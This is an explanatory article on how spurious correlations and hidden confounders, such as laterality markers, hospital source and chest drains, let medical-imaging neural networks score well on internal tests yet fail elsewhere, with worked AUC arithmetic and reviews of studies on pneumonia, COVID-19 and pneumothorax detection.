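# Spurious correlations and hidden confounders in the training data of safety-critical neural networks

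## How a network can learn the wrong feature and still pass its test

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can learn to identify cows by detecting grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses this example to describe a pattern across the field in which neural networks readily learn such features, score well on the usual tests, and then fail where the feature no longer predicts the answer. In a system that reads X-rays or steers a car, such failures can injure people.

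### Training, testing and the random split

A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable weights to compute an output from an input, such as the probability of pneumonia from the pixels of a chest X-ray. Engineers start with random weights and a set of examples, each with a label, ill or healthy, that gives the answer they want. They run some examples through the network and use a formula, the loss, to measure how far the outputs are from the labels. Then they calculate which direction each weight must move to lower the loss, and move each one slightly that way. Gradient training repeats these steps many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to lungs, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

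A large network can memorise the examples it trains on, so engineers keep some out of training. They shuffle the collection and divide it into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. A good score on the test set rules out memorisation but not reliance on a spurious correlation, because a random shuffle spreads the collection's peculiarities evenly across all three sets.

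In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures of the same kind can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

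The validation set has the same weakness, which does damage earlier, while engineers are still choosing a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built sets of 1,000 images in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 98% of the time. In the symmetric version, each of the two kinds of exception had eight training images and two validation images, and two images are far too few to base a choice of model on.

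The best-known example is a story, probably a legend, about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees. In the story, the network passed its held-out test but had learned to recognise the weather on the days the photographs were taken. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions, finds no primary source, and traces the story to a question about brightness that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s.

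### A marker on the image

Medical images carry traces of their acquisition, meaning everything about how an example came to be recorded: the site, the device and its settings, the operator, and the selection of patients. Such a trace, for example a metal marker, a ruler or a black border, is called an artefact.

If a marker appears on the images of 900 of 1,000 ill patients and 100 of 1,000 healthy patients, the rule "marker means ill" is right for 900 patients in each group. That is 90% accuracy without using anything about the disease. A random test split has roughly the same proportions, so the rule scores about 90% there too.

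Medical studies usually report other measures, and the marker rule does just as well on them. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a model calls ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it calls healthy. Both are 90% for the marker rule. They depend on the threshold that the developers set for calling a patient ill, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect model has an AUC of 1, and the marker rule has an AUC of 0.9.

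All of these come from an internal test, which uses held-out data from the same sources as the training set. An external test uses data from sources that were not used in training. The table compares the marker rule with a second rule, which is based on a real sign of the disease and is right 85% of the time at every source.

| Source of the images | Ill with marker | Healthy with marker | Accuracy of "marker means ill" | Accuracy of the real sign |
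|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Hospital with markers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Hospital with the pattern reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% |

Anyone choosing between the two rules on the internal test would choose the marker. A model that uses both cues has the same problem. If the cues err independently, the best policy on the training hospital's data is to follow the marker whenever they disagree, because the marker is right more often. The combined model therefore makes the same yes-or-no calls as the marker rule. Its internal AUC is 0.96, higher than for either cue alone, because its scores are more extreme where the cues agree. At the hospital with random markers, half its calls are wrong.

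The failure is also visible in the original data when performance is measured separately on slices, which are subgroups that share some property. The rule misclassifies all 100 ill patients without a marker and all 100 healthy patients with one.

### Present, readable, relied on

Markers and illness may correlate because one of two hospitals in the collection takes most of the severe cases and also puts markers on its images. The hospital is then a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature of the input and the label, and so makes them correlate. If the dataset doesn't record the hospital, it is an unrecorded confounder, and nobody can check for it directly. Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, as Delzer and Bender do when they attach a "confounder label" to a watermark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,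 and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field's terms, recommends keeping the word for the common cause and points out that a spurious correlation can exist without one. For example, a treatment that follows from a diagnosis predicts the diagnosis well until doctors change whom they treat. Researchers can distinguish such cases with causal graphs, which are diagrams of cause and effect.

A spurious correlation in the training data causes a fault in a model only if the model can extract the correlated feature from its input and uses it. A spurious correlation that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut. People often fail to separate these conditions, mostly by treating proof that a model can extract a feature as proof that it relies on that feature.

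To measure how well a network encodes a feature, researchers usually freeze the trained network, take the numbers it computes internally for each image, and train a small second model to predict the feature from them. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) did this for three chest X-ray networks and recovered the patient's sex with AUCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00. The networks therefore encode sex, but a diagnosis based on those numbers may not depend on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) had already stressed this distinction in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, writing that it was unclear how one could establish actual use. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) also distinguished between encoding an attribute and using it.

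*Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) found that the amount of demographic information in a model did not predict how much the model relied on it. On one set of retinal photographs, the general-purpose model DINOv2 held much less information about age than RETFound, a model specialised in retinas. Age predictions from DINOv2's features explained 34% of the variation in patients' ages, compared with 65% for RETFound. Yet when the researchers erased age from the models' features, DINOv2 lost the most performance of the models compared. On a second set of retinal images, it lost the least. The loss depended on how the label related to age in the data used to train the final classifier. The erasure guarantees removal only of information that a linear classifier can read, so other information about age may have remained.

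A more direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to break the link between that feature and the label, then measure how much accuracy drops. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by shuffling one feature at random across the test images and leaving everything else in place. In the marker example, shuffling the markers lowers the marker rule's accuracy from 90% to 50%, while a model that ignores markers loses no accuracy. The test can only be run on features that someone has already thought to check.

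### Why the easy feature tends to win

The table gives part of the explanation. If the marker predicts the label better than the real sign does, a network lowers its loss by using the marker. But networks also use the marker when the real sign would work better, which Geirhos and colleagues explain with a phrase from linguistics, the "Principle of Least Effort". What counts as effort depends on the network's architecture, the data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. They noted that standard gradient training favours simple functions, and that the most common classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

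In 2020 that claim was a summary of scattered results. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved a version of it for a small two-layer network. Each input is a string of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers match, so neither number predicts the label alone. The third number serves as the marker and agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

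Early in training, the push on the weights for the third number is proportional to ½ − λ. When 10% of the examples are exceptions, ½ − λ is 0.4, and it reaches zero only when the marker is random. The weights for the real rule grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. The gap then widens, because once the network can use the marker to classify most of the examples correctly and confidently, those examples add almost nothing to the loss, and the gradient toward the real rule shrinks exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar gave the network about as many examples as it would need to learn the real rule without the marker. As *d* grows, its accuracy tends to 100% where the marker agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not.

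The theorem applies only when the correlation is nearly perfect, with a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. But in a simulation with 100 numbers per input and 10% exceptions, the same share as in the marker example, the shortcut still dominated and the real rule stayed suppressed. With a larger share of exceptions, the network later learned the real rule in a separate group of neurons, but it also kept the shortcut.

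Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, which suggests that more data can help when the real rule predicts better than the marker. Each rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus extra bits for every example it predicts imperfectly, and the network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the smallest total. Suppose the marker rule takes 100 bits to describe and the real rule takes 1,000, but the real rule saves a tenth of a bit per example. After 9,000 examples, the real rule has the smaller total. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

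By the same arithmetic, still more data from the same sources makes it worthwhile for a network to learn complicated cues that identify the source, such as a large bank of watermarks. In the experiments, the networks then relied less on the digit's shape. A bigger dataset from the same hospitals can therefore stop a network from using one shortcut but lead it to learn another. These are toy problems with cleanly separated features, so the theory can't be used to calculate how many X-rays are enough.

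Not all networks learn simple things first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses simple linear networks in which ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest components of the data one after another, while an idealised form of Muon, a newer training method, learns them all at once. Networks trained on the same data with different methods might therefore learn different shortcuts.

### When errors can injure people

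In a safety-critical system, where errors can injure or kill, an average score can hide the cases that matter. The marker rule scores 90% but sends 100 ill patients home, and it would send the same kind of patient home every time because its errors all fall in one group. Rarer exceptions are even harder to detect. If they make up one case in 1,000, a random test set of 500 images will contain none about 60% of the time, and the score will then be the same whether or not the model handles them correctly.

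The other difference is that the maker of a photo app can release it, wait for complaints and repair it, while an approval body has to decide before wide use, on the evidence available by then, which is often internal. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of them (24.5%). Even an external test reveals a shortcut only if the correlation it relies on is weaker or absent in the new source. If a second hospital places its markers by the same habit as the first, the marker rule will score 90% there too.

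## Hospital markers in chest radiographs: pneumonia and COVID-19

Radiographers place a small metal letter, L or R, at the edge of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals differ in the style and placement of this laterality marker, so it also identifies the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a network can gain from recognising the hospital. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, which differed greatly in the share of images labelled as pneumonia.

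| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues thought the gap, which made the hospital a confounder, had two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, software took them from the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even where the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

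The researchers trained one standard image network, DenseNet-121, on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split and saved Indiana as an external test. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
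| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the internal test, which pools patients from both. But within each hospital it does about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data, so almost all of the improvement comes from comparing patients across hospitals. In Indiana, where that comparison doesn't help, the network's AUC falls to 0.815. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flags 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

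### Scoring 0.86 from the hospital alone

After outside reviewers saw the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray. It gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. Its AUC can be calculated from the counts in the first table.

There are 15,868 pneumonia images at the two hospitals, and 91.5% of them come from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 79.9% come from NIH. Now draw one image at random from each group:

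- The pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The trivial model ranks this pair correctly.
- Both come from the same hospital with probability 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252. This is a tie and counts half.
- The pneumonia image comes from NIH and the other from Mount Sinai with probability 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017. The model gets this pair wrong.

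The AUC is 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 on their test set, which held about a fifth of the patients.

The same arithmetic nearly reproduces the real network's AUC. Suppose a network always ranks Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients and uses the rest of the image only to order patients within each hospital, with the jointly trained network's AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pairs within Mount Sinai make up 0.184 of all pairs, and pairs within NIH make up 0.068, so the pooled AUC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929, close to the measured 0.931. An AUC of 0.931 therefore requires no more skill at reading lungs than the single-hospital networks had, although the match doesn't prove that the network worked this way.

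The network would also have had no trouble telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system each image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% in both cases, and for 737 of 771 Indiana images. Laterality markers were especially influential, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in machine settings, processing or file compression may have been enough to distinguish the hospitals.

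Pooling the hospitals did not make the network worse in Indiana, though, where its score of 0.815 was the highest of the three. The harm was that its internal test score of 0.931 overstated its performance there. The Indiana score is also imprecise because it is based on only 39 pneumonia cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### Changing only the gap in prevalence

Performance can drop on external data for many reasons. Indiana's patients were less ill than Mount Sinai's, its machines were different, and human curators had assigned its labels. Any of these differences could lower the score of a network that had learned only real signs of pneumonia.

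Zech and colleagues therefore varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia experimentally. They drew five cohorts from the same two hospitals, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women, but the division of cases between the hospitals differed. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients with the same division, then on the Indiana data. The second column below applies the earlier calculation to each cohort to show the score from predicting pneumonia by hospital alone.

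| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal and external scores were practically the same. As the prevalence gap widened in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell.

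This is much stronger evidence than the original external test, because the hospitals, machines, labelling methods, network and amount of data all stayed the same. Harder images in Indiana would explain a low score there, but not why moving pneumonia cases from one hospital to the other raises the internal score from 0.739 to 0.899. The result also holds in both directions, so it can't be due to a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients.

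The most extreme training cohorts contain almost no pneumonia from one of the hospitals, so a network trained on them also has less variety of real disease to learn from, which could account for part of the decline in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores also overlap. The rise in the internal scores is better supported than the decline in Indiana.

### Departments and scanners inside one hospital

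Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai's portable X-rays as coming from either the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered how the network could distinguish the departments only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white inverted and with distinctive text.

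Newer models still encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the internal representations of large pretrained models identified the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 85.7% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 46.6% accuracy. The models do not necessarily rely on this information.

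In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a network actually relies on shortcuts, but their results were inconclusive. They used PadChest, a collection from one Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. In their training data, 219 of about 34,400 images from one make showed a collapsed lung, against 29 of about 34,700 from the other. They attached small classifiers to 17 successive points in MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text, and measured each classifier's confidence. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread across an image raises confidence at early layers, while a local mark raises it later. Confidence rose early in this study, as it would with scanner noise. But one make's images also had an "R" in the corner, and only four of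 its test images showed a collapsed lung, so the researchers could not tell which cue caused the rise.

### COVID-19 data with no exceptions

Mount Sinai and NIH each contributed patients with and without pneumonia, so a network that relied on the hospital still made some errors during training. In many of the COVID-19 datasets that researchers assembled in 2020, each source contributed only infected or only uninfected patients. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers collected them wherever they could and added images of uninfected patients from older collections. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly.

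In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 COVID-19 images that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had also used. They called the confounding in such datasets near worst-case. A network trained on the combined images had an AUC of 0.995 on internal test data but 0.70 on images from Spain. These figures are from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2021.

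In the second dataset, made up of the Spanish images, the uninfected patients all came from one hospital and an earlier period, while the infected patients came from several hospitals. The dataset had looked safer than the first because both groups came from the same region and one research team had published both collections. A network trained on it scored 0.992 on internal test images but 0.76 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues described the loss as half of the models' performance. As a share of performance above chance (0.5), the loss was about 60% for the first network and 47% for the second.

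The researchers checked several other explanations for the drop. An older, simpler network and a logistic regression on fixed image features had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't explain it. Training the network to predict COVID-19 alone, rather than alongside 14 other findings, didn't help either. The most plausible explanation other than confounding was that the "COVID-19" label meant different things in the two datasets. Images in journal articles tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a clear X-ray. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

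Some standard remedies can't work in these datasets because the label and the source coincide completely. For example, one family of methods trains a network to ignore any information that reveals an image's source. Here, that would also make the network ignore everything that distinguishes infected from uninfected patients.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To find out what the networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that most influence an output but may not do so reliably. The maps often highlighted laterality markers and image edges as well as lungs. The researchers also trained generative networks to redraw uninfected images to resemble infected ones, and the reverse. The redrawing made the lungs hazier or clearer, and haziness is a real sign of the disease, but it also altered markers and borders. The classifiers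 usually assigned the redrawn images to the new class. Because the lungs and the artefacts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects on the classifiers.

Editing one feature at a time can show whether a model relies on it. Researchers swapped only the laterality markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score as much.

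They ran the same test on posture. Patients' shoulders tended to sit at the upper edge of the frame in the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker or shoulder position can greatly change the output, but not how often it does.

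Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, tried to trace such cues to particular parts of a network. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches, 196 in their model, and its attention heads set how much information to take from each patch. One of the model's 144 heads put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of corner text in an X-ray, compared with 0.5% if the weight were spread evenly. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, the head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much weight as the centre of the chest. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and did not rise in the others.

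Muhumuza and Kalenzi call this a shortcut that ordinary testing can't detect, but their evidence doesn't show that the classifier uses the text in its diagnoses. They found the head in a model trained only on everyday photographs, so its behavior did not come from any hospital's data. Further training on 200 X-rays barely changed it. In a version that other developers had trained to diagnose chest conditions, switching the head off changed 4.9% of predictions for images with the corner pattern and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three suspect heads together also had no specific effect. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network duplicate the information. It is equally possible that the classifier detects the text but doesn't use it. A more direct test would be to edit the text and check whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers.

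### Blanking out the lungs

If a network can diagnose a lung disease from X-ray images that don't show the lungs, its training data are probably biased. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* states that, on unbiased data, the AUC should fall towards 0.5 as more of the lungs is removed from the images.

Several COVID-19 models could classify chest X-rays with the lungs removed. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, accuracy barely changed when networks were trained on images without lungs, and some of those networks outperformed ones trained only on lungs. *MultiCOVID* reports accuracies between 67% and 74% for whole images, lungs alone and everything except the lungs. Some information outside the lungs, such as the size of the heart, is a legitimate basis for classification, but the tubes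 and catheters that accompany treatment are not.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful version of this experiment on PadChest with five chest conditions. Removing the lungs along their exact outline leaves a hole whose shape can itself reveal disease, so they also removed a rectangle around the lungs. Networks trained and tested on those images still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, with pneumonia the lowest. A radiology resident with five years' experience read a sample of the blanked images and found 2 of the 35 instances of these conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view.

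Networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on the rectangle-blanked images scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on complete X-rays from NIH. The low scores could reflect reliance on cues that exist only at the Spanish hospital, but the networks also hadn't been trained on complete X-rays. Networks trained on lungs alone did almost as badly on the NIH images, so the change of format probably explains part of the drop.

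Blanking out everything except the lungs does not necessarily remove the signs of an image's source. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tried this with four networks on a version of COVIDx, a popular public dataset that takes all its uninfected patients from one collection and its infected patients from five others. Performance hardly changed. With only the lungs visible, 95% to 98% of the networks' positive calls were correct on COVIDx, but only 61% to 63% were correct on Spanish data, where half the patients were infected. The lung pixels must therefore also contain signs of the source. Dhont and colleagues attribute these to overall differences in contrast or noise, which remained after they standardised the brightness of every image.

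They also swapped the sources of the two classes, as in the reversed row of the marker example. They trained networks on infected patients from Spain and uninfected patients from COVIDx, then tested them on infected patients from COVIDx and uninfected patients from Spain. Judging from the published figures, each network classified more than nine in ten of the uninfected Spanish patients as infected. When the training and test data were exchanged, the networks detected only 4% to 8% of the infected patients, fewer than random guessing would.

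### Detectives for contrast and sharpness

Contrast and sharpness are difficult to check by eye and difficult to remove, because lung disease also appears in an image as changes in contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built classifiers that look only for these differences. They randomly divided 46,894 X-rays of patients with no findings into two equal groups and altered the contrast of one group, so a network trained to separate the groups could rely only on contrast. They trained a second classifier for sharpness in the same way.

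Each model for detecting confounders was then tested twice. The first test used COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The models should find no confounder in these data, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. For the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class in the same dataset, and the models separated the classes perfectly.

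On COVIDx, the certified detectives distinguished infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast, although neither had been trained on COVID-19. On three datasets curated by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these datasets contained Spanish images from the same source as DeGrave's images of infected patients, but its uninfected patients came from the same hospitals as the infected ones instead of from an older collection.

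Zhang and colleagues also trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data:

| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC on three external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Choosing between the models by their internal scores would have led to the wrong choice. The two training sets differ in more than contrast and sharpness, so comparing the models doesn't show how much of the collapse in performance is due to those two cues. Each detection method finds only the difference it was built to find. The first test also assumes that the Henry Ford data are clean. The researchers supported this assumption with how they collected the data and the steady performance of models trained on them.

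### What an external test can miss

External tests exposed most of the failures above, but DeGrave and colleagues warned that such tests miss any shortcut whose correlation also holds at the new hospital.

The X-ray beam, for example, usually enters from the back when a patient can stand at the detector, and often from the front when the patient is very ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of infected patients and 20% of the others are imaged from the front at every hospital. Ranking patients by beam direction alone then gives an AUC of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70 in both internal and external tests.

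DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise beam direction and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both of their datasets. Some of the external AUC of 0.70 may therefore also come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected real signs of COVID-19, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share. They showed that these cues carry over to new hospitals and that at least one of them affects the output.

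Sourget and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict diagnoses from such cues alone. Given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, it reached AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image network has to beat these figures before anyone can credit it with detecting disease from the image.

Zech and colleagues also worried that a network could treat a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia. Such a network might work at any hospital that reserves portable machines for its sickest patients, but it would add little for the doctor who ordered the scan and already knows how ill the patient is.

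*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that cropping images to the lungs made the models slightly worse on patients from a British hospital trust. The paper suggests that cropping removed useful shortcuts, such as text on the images, but it did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the shortcuts helped the models even on data meant to expose reliance on them.

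A fall in performance on an external test can also mislead. Zech and colleagues noted that external scores can be higher or lower than internal ones for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as cleaner labels or more severe disease. An external test is more informative when the testers know which correlations differ between the two sources, which requires someone to have recorded them.

### Use in hospitals

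Few of these COVID-19 models seem to have been used in patient care. In an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computer science, DeGrave judged that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", but noted that complete information was unavailable. Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability. The article mentions evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of the models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

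Dhont and colleagues tested the public version of COVID-Net, which its developers had trained on COVIDx. In the COVIDx test set, it detected 77% of infected patients, and 99% of its positive predictions were correct. Among Spanish patients, half of whom were infected, it detected 41% of those infected, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct, barely better than chance.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution contributing to a dataset supply both infected and uninfected patients. This breaks the perfect link between source and label, but the proportions can still differ between sites, as they did between Mount Sinai and NIH, which had each supplied both kinds of patient. Judging by the engineered cohorts, developers would also need to balance prevalence across sites,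 and across the scanners and departments within each site, which they can do only for variables they have recorded.

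## Chest drains and the detection of collapsed lungs

Balancing a dataset across hospitals doesn't remove a shortcut that comes with the disease itself. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Without treatment, some forms end in respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors may observe the patient, operate, or insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is clearly visible on X-rays while it is in place.

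Doctors X-ray patients with chest drains again to check on the lung, and those images can enter the hospital's archive labelled as pneumothorax. In a dataset built from the archive, most positive images may therefore show patients who have already been diagnosed and treated. Doctors need a detection tool for patients who have not yet been treated. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that X-rays at a Munich hospital waited about an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software could move the urgent images to the front of the queue, but only if it recognises a pneumothorax without a drain beside it.

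### A radiologist looks through the errors

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. The NIH labels cover 14 conditions but not drains. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

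The researchers called the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unrecognised subgroups that may affect how a model trains, how well it performs and what happens to patients. They expected models to do worse on a subgroup that is rare, has unreliable labels, shows only subtle signs or lacks a feature that usually accompanies the label. They found examples of each in three kinds of X-ray:

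| Subgroup | Why it might fail | Measure | Whole class | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical hip fractures | Rare (13% of fractures) | Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Subtle hip fractures | Faint signs, and rare (6%) | Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Degenerative joint disease | The labels miss 40% of cases | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | Lacks the usual accompanying feature | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |

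Pneumothoraces without a drain were the minority, and the researchers thought the labels for these cases were less reliable, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't by itself prove that the network relied on drains.

### How the average hides the untreated

The AUC is calculated from pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If ill patients with drains and those without are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is therefore the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by the number of ill patients in each group.

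Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the experiment with networks trained on CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford. Their test sets each had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. They varied only how many of the ill patients had drains:

| Ill patients in the test set | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
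|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On CheXpert, the score for the mixed set, 0.81, is exactly the average of 0.85 and 0.77. With drains in 80% of the ill patients, the same networks would score 0.83 without being any better at finding untreated patients. In a more extreme, invented example, a model that scores 0.95 on treated patients and guesses on untreated ones would have an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

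By this rule, the figures from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues are slightly inconsistent. With drains in 80% of cases, the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 is 0.91, not the reported 0.87. The 80% share may be wrong, or the comparison groups may have differed. The finding was repeated on CheXpert, so the direction of the gap between cases with and without drains is still fairly secure.

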